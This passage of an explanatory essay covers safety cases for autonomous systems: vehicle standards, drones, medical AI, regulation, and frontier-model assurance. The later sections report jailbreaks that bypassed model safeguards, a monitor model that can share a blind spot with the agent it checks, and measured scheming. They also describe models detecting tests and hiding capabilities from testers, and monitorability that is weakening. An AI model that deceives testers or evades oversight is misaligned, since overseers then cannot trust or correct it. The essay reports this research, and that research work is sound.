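At 20 metres a second (45 mph), with a reaction time of half a second and braking rates of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 18 metres. If a wet road reduces the rates to 4 and 6, it needs 27. The safety case must therefore state and justify its assumptions about brakes and road surface. The concept also covers partial failures. If the long-range sensors fail, for example, the car may continue only at a speed its short-range sensors can handle.

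In the fourth phase the developers divide these requirements among the sensors, software and brakes, and in the fifth they show that the design can meet them. A second camera of the same type adds little, because low sun may blind both (a common mode failure). Hawkins and colleagues therefore call for diverse components and ask designers to consider an independent monitor that checks the car's behaviour as it drives. In the sixth phase the developers work upwards from the chosen parts to find hazardous failures. For this phase, Hawkins and colleagues add guide words to HAZOP, including "intermittent", for a cyclist whom the software detects only in some frames, and "erroneous but credible", for a position that is wrong but plausible.

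The seventh phase deals with operation outside the intended domain, which may happen when a flash flood catches the car or a diversion sends a motorway-only car down a minor road. The car must first recognise that it has left the domain. In one example, it judges rainfall by the sensor that controls the windscreen wipers, which switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the permitted limit. In showers, the car could repeatedly switch between judging itself inside and outside the domain, so it may be safer to treat it as outside for a minimum time. It also needs a strategy for reaching the lowest available risk, because it cannot change the weather to return to its domain in the way that a submarine robot can rise when it has gone too deep. The eighth phase, verification, tests the subsystems and then the whole car, on the road and in simulation, and adds the results to the safety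 case.

SACE doesn't cover safety management after deployment or groups of cooperating machines, and it takes the decision about how safe is safe enough as an input. Its funder, Lloyd’s Register Foundation, calls it the first detailed process for making a safety case for an autonomous system in the announcement *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*. But SACE has less of a track record than AMLAS, as McDermid and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, and the 2026 guidance still describes its fuller case studies as planned.

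The Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on autonomous systems (SASWG) offers a looser alternative, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024). It uses words such as "appropriate" to suit every industry and development method. Users of the previous edition, V3, are expected to justify how they interpret such words. McDermid and colleagues say that generic frameworks like this usually lack objective criteria for compliance. SACE, like AMLAS, leaves open how much evidence is enough, but it specifies the documents each phase must produce, so an assessor can see when one is missing.

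Railways show how much the setting can contribute to safety. London's driverless Docklands Light Railway has a good safety record, but barriers keep people off its tracks and signals control its traffic. Main lines are more open. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE into SACRED, a method for assessing a train that is still only a concept. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, McDermid and colleagues, 2025) uses part of SACRED to argue for judging safety route by route, since human drivers also have to learn each line. Drivers need to see a signal 4 to 8 seconds before they pass it, which at 125 mph means from 220 to 440 metres away. In a small check at 400 metres, a detector based on an existing railway data set found no signal. Robots that inspect remote or hazardous places are difficult to assure because nobody is near enough to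 help. McDermid's *Assurance of Remote Inspection Robots* lists slow or intermittent communications and missions that last months, during which the robot has to respond to its own faults.

### Levels of autonomy and human supervisors

A car usually has a person inside who could take over. Engineers commonly use a scale from the standards body SAE International to grade cars by how much they rely on that person. At level 2 the driver supervises all the time. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. At level 4 the car needs no driver within the conditions it was designed for, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

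McDermid and colleagues doubt that these levels are much use for safety. They argue that sharing control around levels 2 and 3 may be more dangerous than the higher levels 4 or 5, because people supervise machines badly and need time to take over. They prefer to analyse which tasks the person and the machine each perform, and what risks follow. The levels do define whether drivers have to watch the road, which the law needs to settle, but a regulator cannot use them to judge whether a particular driver could take over in time.

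Drivers often could not take over in time. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking control. At 70 mph, the car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers also get bored watching a system that seldom fails, and they lose skill when they rarely drive. McDermid cites Volvo data on emergency braking in which a third of drivers took control promptly, a third waited for the automation and acted late, and a third did nothing because they did not want to interfere.

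A supervisor who cannot prevent an accident may still be blamed for it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. McDermid uses the crash to illustrate the liability gap, because Uber had no case to answer under Arizona law. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some blame by the tests in *Mind the Gaps*, having known the task and been able to reach the brake. But Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly, and the driver was easier to prosecute than the people who designed it.

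Burton and colleagues find a similar problem in medicine. A doctor gains little from an advisory system if they check every recommendation, but if they accept them all, they are no longer really making the decision. If the advice turns out badly, the patient can still sue the doctor for relying on it unreasonably. Naming a human supervisor in a safety case is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developers also show that the supervisor has the time, information and practice to step in.

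### Who gains and who bears the risk

A car might meet every safety requirement and its use still be unfair to some of the people around it. Porter, Habli and colleagues, including McDermid, extend the safety case to this problem in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2024). Their pattern, PRAISE, uses GSN to argue that using a system in a given setting is ethically acceptable. The argument rests on four principles from medical ethics: the system should do good, cause no unjustified harm, respect people's capacity to run their own lives, and share benefits and risks fairly. Transparency supports all four. Under the pattern, using a system is acceptable if no affected group could reasonably object to it.

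Porter and colleagues apply the pattern to an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre. Passengers and the firm running the service would benefit, while pedestrians and cyclists would share the road with the taxis even if they never used one. If the service cut injuries in the city from 100 a year to 70 but raised injuries among cyclists from 10 to 20, an argument about total harm would favour the taxis. Under PRAISE, the cyclists would have a reasonable objection, because they would bear more risk so that others could benefit. The firm might answer it by slowing the taxis near cycle lanes. This would delay passengers by a few minutes, which is easier to justify to them than extra injuries are to cyclists.

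Some researchers think the affected people should help design the argument. On that view, PRAISE involves them too late, because others have already chosen the principles by the time cyclists can dispute the firm's evidence. Porter and colleagues reply that their approach is a hybrid in which they supply the template but intend the people affected to help fill it in and check it for each use, and may change it in response. That is a reasonable answer if this happens in practice. PRAISE still depends on somebody deciding which objections are reasonable, and a firm that pays for the argument has an interest in that decision.

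### Regulating self-driving vehicles

The day after the Arizona death, McDermid said there were no good frameworks for assessing the safety of self-driving cars, especially those that learn, and that technology was ahead of the law. In the University of York's *Expert Reaction* (2018), he called for accidents and near misses to be reported and analysed, as in aviation, and for regulators to agree on what data cars should record. A year later the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a safety assurance scheme for automated vehicles. McDermid welcomed it in the University of York's *Expert Reaction* (2019), but warned that assurance must continue through every software update. He also wanted extra training for the "user-in-charge", the person who may have to take over, because the driving test does not assess how well people monitor a self-driving car.

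McDermid took part in work on responsible innovation in self-driving vehicles in 2022 and joined the Department for Transport's College of Experts in 2024. In June 2026 he joined the department's Science Advisory Council (University of York, *John McDermid appointed to Department for Transport’s Science Advisory Council*, 2026). That month the department opened a consultation on its draft statement of safety principles (Department for Transport, *Automated Vehicles*, 2026). Under a 2024 Act, ministers must give particular weight to the statement when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on British roads.

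The draft statement requires self-driving vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Ten principles describe the expected behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and anticipating hazards, and some closely match York's methods. Vehicles should drive themselves only within their design limits, as SACE requires. They should also not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, a concern that the robo-taxi example illustrates with cyclists. The Department for Transport expects an international regulation to take effect in early 2027, if countries adopt it, and this would also require manufacturers to produce a safety case. But the draft does not cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person, which was one of McDermid's main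 worries in 2019. The department leaves that to other rules.

A rival approach is to judge vehicles by their crashes. The department cites research by Waymo, the American robo-taxi company, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Such results have an advantage over any safety case because they include harm from hazards nobody foresaw.

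The department nevertheless rejected a numerical target. British trials are too small to produce significant results soon, collision rates vary between kinds of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Crash figures also become available only after the vehicles are in use. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's 56.7 million miles, the rule would establish only that its rate was below 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

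Waymo's crash record is already better evidence about serious injuries than an argument about its design could be, at least in the cities where it drives. But the record compares Waymo with drivers in general, and a careful and competent driver would be harder to beat. It also does not show how safe another company's cars would be, or how safe Waymo's would be on British roads. A new company has no crash record when it applies for permission, so the regulator has to decide from the company's tests, simulations and safety case, and then check that decision against later crashes.

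## Assuring systems that use frontier AI

SACE and AMLAS both start from a known job, such as driving on the main roads of one city. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has no single job. A company trains a large language model, and its customers use it to answer medical questions, write software or plan a ship's voyage. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare how safety engineers and AI researchers approach such models and look for ideas each group could borrow from the other.

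### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid uses "downstream safety" to mean safety judged in the setting where people use a system. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety concerns the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Typical questions are whether it could evade human control, or whether it would explain how to make a bomb.

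A brake engineer can calculate a stopping distance and has decades of data on how brakes fail, but nobody can calculate what a language model will write from the billions of numbers inside it. Upstream researchers therefore rely on evaluations, which test how a finished model behaves. In *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024), McDermid wants a stronger "science of evaluation" to show what such tests can and cannot establish.

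Upstream and downstream researchers also look for and control risks differently. A downstream engineer asks what could go wrong with a particular car on a particular road, while an upstream tester searches for dangerous capabilities, often by red-teaming, in which people act as attackers. Downstream controls include spare components, independent monitors and limits on where a machine may operate. Upstream developers mostly train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict who can use it.

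Downstream engineers can learn about general weaknesses from upstream research and use them much as a HAZOP team uses guide words. One such weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions it meets in use. This is too vague to design against on its own, but McDermid and colleagues make it specific with the example of a car that moves from France to Germany, or from the United States to Britain.

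French motorways have a speed limit of 130 km/h, while parts of the German autobahn have none. Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h needs six seconds to pull out and pass a lorry. In that time, a vehicle approaching from behind gains 33 metres at the French limit, but 150 metres at 200 km/h on the autobahn. A car whose model was trained in France might treat a gap of 100 metres as ample and pull out in front of a much faster vehicle in Germany. Knowing this hazard, the engineer can write a requirement for how far back the car must see and how well it must judge speed. The American car in Britain has a different hazard and requirement, because the nearest traffic at a junction comes from the right instead of the left.

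McDermid and colleagues propose a similar division for regulators. National AI bodies would oversee general-purpose models, and sector regulators, such as those for aviation or medicine, would oversee their use in each industry. Each regulator would then do the work it has the expertise for. A transport department, for example, is poorly placed to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But the sector regulator would depend on evidence that the model's developer holds, and a safety case for a car could go out of date when a developer overseas updates the model. The division therefore works only if the two kinds of regulator share what they know.

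### Controls inside and outside the model

People often call the controls on a language model guardrails. A road guardrail is separate from the car and stops it whatever the reason it left the road, whereas a model's training to refuse dangerous requests is part of the model and fails if someone can disguise the request. York's white paper on the subject, announced in the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), treats the metaphor as too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific controls.

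The sepsis treatment system built with AMLAS shows what a control inside a model can do. Its model recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can send the pressure dangerously high or low, or disturb the heart's rhythm. Habli and colleagues report that the original model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35% of 2,160 cases, whereas clinicians had made so large a change in only 3% of the same cases. The developers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a penalty to its training:

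penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. A change of 0.7 adds no penalty, a change of 1.0 adds 0.25λ and a change of 1.75 adds λ. After retraining, the share of large changes fell to 8%. This is a big improvement but still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, because the penalty discourages large changes without forbidding them. The comparison measures how closely the model follows the clinicians, not whether patients do better.

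A control outside the model could be a pump that blocks any change above 0.75 until a doctor confirms it. This would work whatever the reason for the model's recommendation, but it would delay treatment in the few cases where a patient needs a large change immediately.

For physical machines, McDermid prefers outside controls that do not themselves use frontier AI. His practical example is the work of SAIF Systems, which has demonstrated conventional controls that keep a drone out of no-fly zones while a language model flies it. The same approach could stop the drone from stalling. A fixed-wing drone needs more speed in a banked turn than in level flight, and its stall speed at bank angle φ is

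*v* = *v*₀ / √(cos φ)

where *v*₀ is the stall speed in level flight. Suppose *v*₀ is 15 metres a second and the language model orders a turn at 18 metres a second with a bank of 60 degrees. The stall speed in that turn is 21 metres a second, so the drone would fall. A simple program between the model and the wing surfaces could keep the speed at least 10% above the stall speed, which at 18 metres a second limits the bank to about 33 degrees. The program needs no understanding of language, and engineers can test it by established methods.

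The two controls affect each other. At that speed and bank, the drone's turning radius is about 51 metres. If it is flying straight at a no-fly zone, the other control has to start the turn at least that far from the boundary, and earlier in a tailwind. Both controls may also depend on the same sensors, which would expose them to the same common mode failure as the syringe pump and its monitor.

Workplace safety has a well-known order of preference for controls, with five steps. It is close to the ranking Pumfrey gave for software hazards. For the drone it might look like this:

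| Order | Kind of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the hazard | Do the inspection with a fixed camera and no drone |
| 2 | Substitute something less dangerous | Use a drone too light to injure anyone badly |
| 3 | Engineer a barrier | Block commands that would cause a stall or enter a no-fly zone |
| 4 | Change how people work | Have a trained pilot watch each flight |
| 5 | Protect the people exposed | Give ground staff helmets |

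McDermid applies the same principle to frontier AI. Verifiable engineered controls come first, and human monitoring backs them up if they are not enough. Training a model to refuse harmful requests fits awkwardly into this order, because developers engineer it but nobody can yet verify it as they could verify the stall program. In 2024, American government testers found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, could make Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet assist with harmful requests. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the time its testers needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

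Another common control is a second AI model that monitors the first. McDermid and colleagues warn that this arrangement is prone to common mode failure. Suppose an AI agent takes a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks and its monitor misses one dangerous action in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. But two models of the same kind have learned from similar data by similar methods, and a prompt that misleads one may mislead the other. If the monitor misses half of the agent's dangerous actions for this reason, one gets through every 2,000 tasks, fifty times as often.

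A simple monitor that works differently from the system it checks is well suited to drones, because a no-fly zone is just a shape on a map. This approach is much harder to apply to an agent that writes software. No short program can decide whether a thousand lines of new code are malicious, so developers use another model as the monitor, partly because they have no alternative.

### The BIG argument

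Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, with McDermid as last author, bring these levels together in the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument. It is balanced because it weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, integrated because it links social and technical claims, and grounded because it builds on established safety practice. Its four modules are written in GSN, and three of them come from York's earlier methods.

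For an autonomous ferry, for example, the top-level ethics argument follows PRAISE and covers whether passengers, crew and other boats share the benefits and risks fairly. It rests on one or more system arguments, perhaps one for the ferry and one for its control room on shore, which use SACE to address hazards such as a collision in fog. Each system argument rests on arguments about the models inside that system. A neural network trained only to recognise other vessels gets an AMLAS argument. If the ferry also uses a language model to plan voyages, the fourth module covers that model's general capabilities.

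Developers often adapt a general-purpose model for one purpose, so the two kinds of model argument can be linked. For example, if the voyage planner looks up harbour rules before it answers, the developers can justify that addition in the purpose-specific argument and the underlying model in the general-purpose one. Requirements pass down the structure and evidence passes up, so an investigator should be able to trace a collision back to the requirement that failed and the data behind it.

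For the fourth module, Habli and colleagues adapt a structure that Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. The top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Those controls may include the model's own trustworthy behaviour or oversight by "credible AI advisors", a term the developer must define in the York version.

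Habli and colleagues also question whether a capability can be dangerous by itself. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon does harm only if somebody wants to make one and can get the materials. This resembles McDermid's argument in 2002 that software is neither safe nor unsafe until it controls something. Habli and colleagues' reasoning is less convincing for agents, which can run programs and send messages without a person carrying out each step. The paper makes an exception for behaviours such as hiding a capability during tests or undermining oversight. It recommends showing with high confidence that models do not behave this way, whatever their use, and assessing the safety risk after somebody decides where to deploy them.

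The paper illustrates its modules with separate examples and does not contain a complete safety case for a system built on a frontier model. SAFER-ADS, a York project led by Simon Burton, is working towards one for driving. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), the centre received £460,000 from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, to study how frontier models could drive a car in simulation. The team planned to examine whether arguments for narrow components, such as one that classifies objects, still work when AI does more of the driving, and to write a safety case compatible with current car standards.

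### Company frameworks and their tests

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Late that year the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, graded six leading developers on safety. None got more than a C overall, and no safety framework scored above D+. McDermid was not surprised, and wrote in December 2024 that the frameworks emphasised "post development testing" rather than "design for safety".

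He thought different uses needed different approaches. For a general chatbot, he saw testing for broad harms as the only realistic approach for the time being, and called design for safety a research question. For AI that controls a physical machine, he wanted layers of protection so that no single failure could kill someone. In February 2025, after more companies had published commitments, McDermid (2025) wrote in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* that it remained to be seen how the companies would keep them.

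According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Several of the frameworks refer to layered protection, and some refer to safety cases. Developers have also changed how they train models. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported that one training method cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1% in their tests. Work of this kind makes McDermid's contrast less sharp than it was in 2024. But the evidence that the training worked still came from testing the finished model. AI developers have no equivalent of the calculations an aircraft designer uses to work out the load on a wing before building it.

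Meanwhile, the tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. In AMLAS, verifiers hide their test cases from the developers. With a frontier model, they may also need to prevent the model from detecting that it is being tested.

Monitoring after release could make up for weak tests, but it is becoming harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical arrangement in which one frontier agent monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning, alongside ordinary security monitoring. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent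 are weakening, some faster than they expected. McDermid's 2024 criticism therefore no longer describes everything companies do, but the reliance on testing that he criticised is a bigger weakness now than it was then.

McDermid has been a senior adviser on the *International AI Safety Report* for its 2024 interim version and its full reports in 2025 and 2026. Senior advisers review a consolidated draft, as do a panel nominated by governments and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers decide which comments to take up, so the wording is theirs and not McDermid's. The 2026 report lists safety cases among the methods for analysing risk and defines them much as York does. It gives more space to defence-in-depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that others still work when one fails. The report compares this with using vaccines, masks and hand-washing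 against infection. For AI, the layers include controls outside the model, such as restrictions on the materials for a biological weapon. The report also finds no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release.

### Disputes over safety cases for frontier models

A safety case covers a particular use in a particular setting, but nobody can list in advance all the uses of a general-purpose model. For weak models, defenders of capability-based safety cases reasonably argue that a developer does not need to know who will use a model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. But this argument is already failing for the strongest models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. The developers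 then have to argue that the safeguards work against any user, which is much harder to show.

Engineers also know little about how these models fail. SHARD's five guide words cover the ways a pump's commands can go wrong, but no comparable list exists for a model that can produce any text. A developer may test thoroughly for the dangers it has thought of but miss the most important one.

Even with a complete list, reviewers would still have to decide how confident to be in the whole argument. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In practice they are not independent, because one mistaken belief about how models behave in tests could undermine several of them. Bench tests can supply some of the numbers for a pump sensor, but 95% would be little more than a guess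 for the claim that a model is not hiding its abilities. The 3/*n* rule does not help with that claim if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

Despite these problems, researchers at AISI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere have developed capability-based cases since 2024. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes, which they define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a developer should deploy a model for a set period, which gives a regulator a definite decision to review.

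In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this approach uses the name of the safety case without enough of its method. McDermid is not an author, but he and Habli had adapted Clymer's structure a year earlier. Feakins and colleagues point out that proponents justify safety cases by their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. If frontier developers leave out the rest, they cannot cite aviation's experience to justify their own safety cases.

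They also think a focus on catastrophe leaves hazards undefined. A model that pursues a wrongly specified goal may do minor harm in one setting and enormous harm in another, and it is unclear when the goal becomes a hazard. They propose starting with hazardous events and tracing controls through development, deployment and use. To stop a model from helping to make weapons, for example, a developer would examine the training data, train the model to refuse, add further safeguards, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

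The critique is strongest on development, because a developer that knows what went into the training data has evidence that no test of the finished model can supply. Some complaints are weaker. Feakins and colleagues fault one published case for supporting a claim with evidence without an argument in between, but the lowest goals in their own example are also supported directly by evidence. They also overstate the gap in earlier work, since AISI researchers had already briefly discussed steps during development. Much of the evidence in their example comes from the frontier AI research they criticise, so their structure organises that evidence better but doesn't make it more reliable.

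Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would rather companies published risk reports than safety cases, because he thinks that having to argue for safety distorts people's judgement. Leveson has a similar worry about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That would help only if the developer is willing to record unfavourable evidence.

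Neither side has a good way to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity would appear infinite. They suggest the British test of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, which weighs cost against benefit. But if the possible loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth any finite cost, so a developer applying the test could never justify stopping. Somebody would first have to assign the outcome a finite severity or set a probability low enough to accept.
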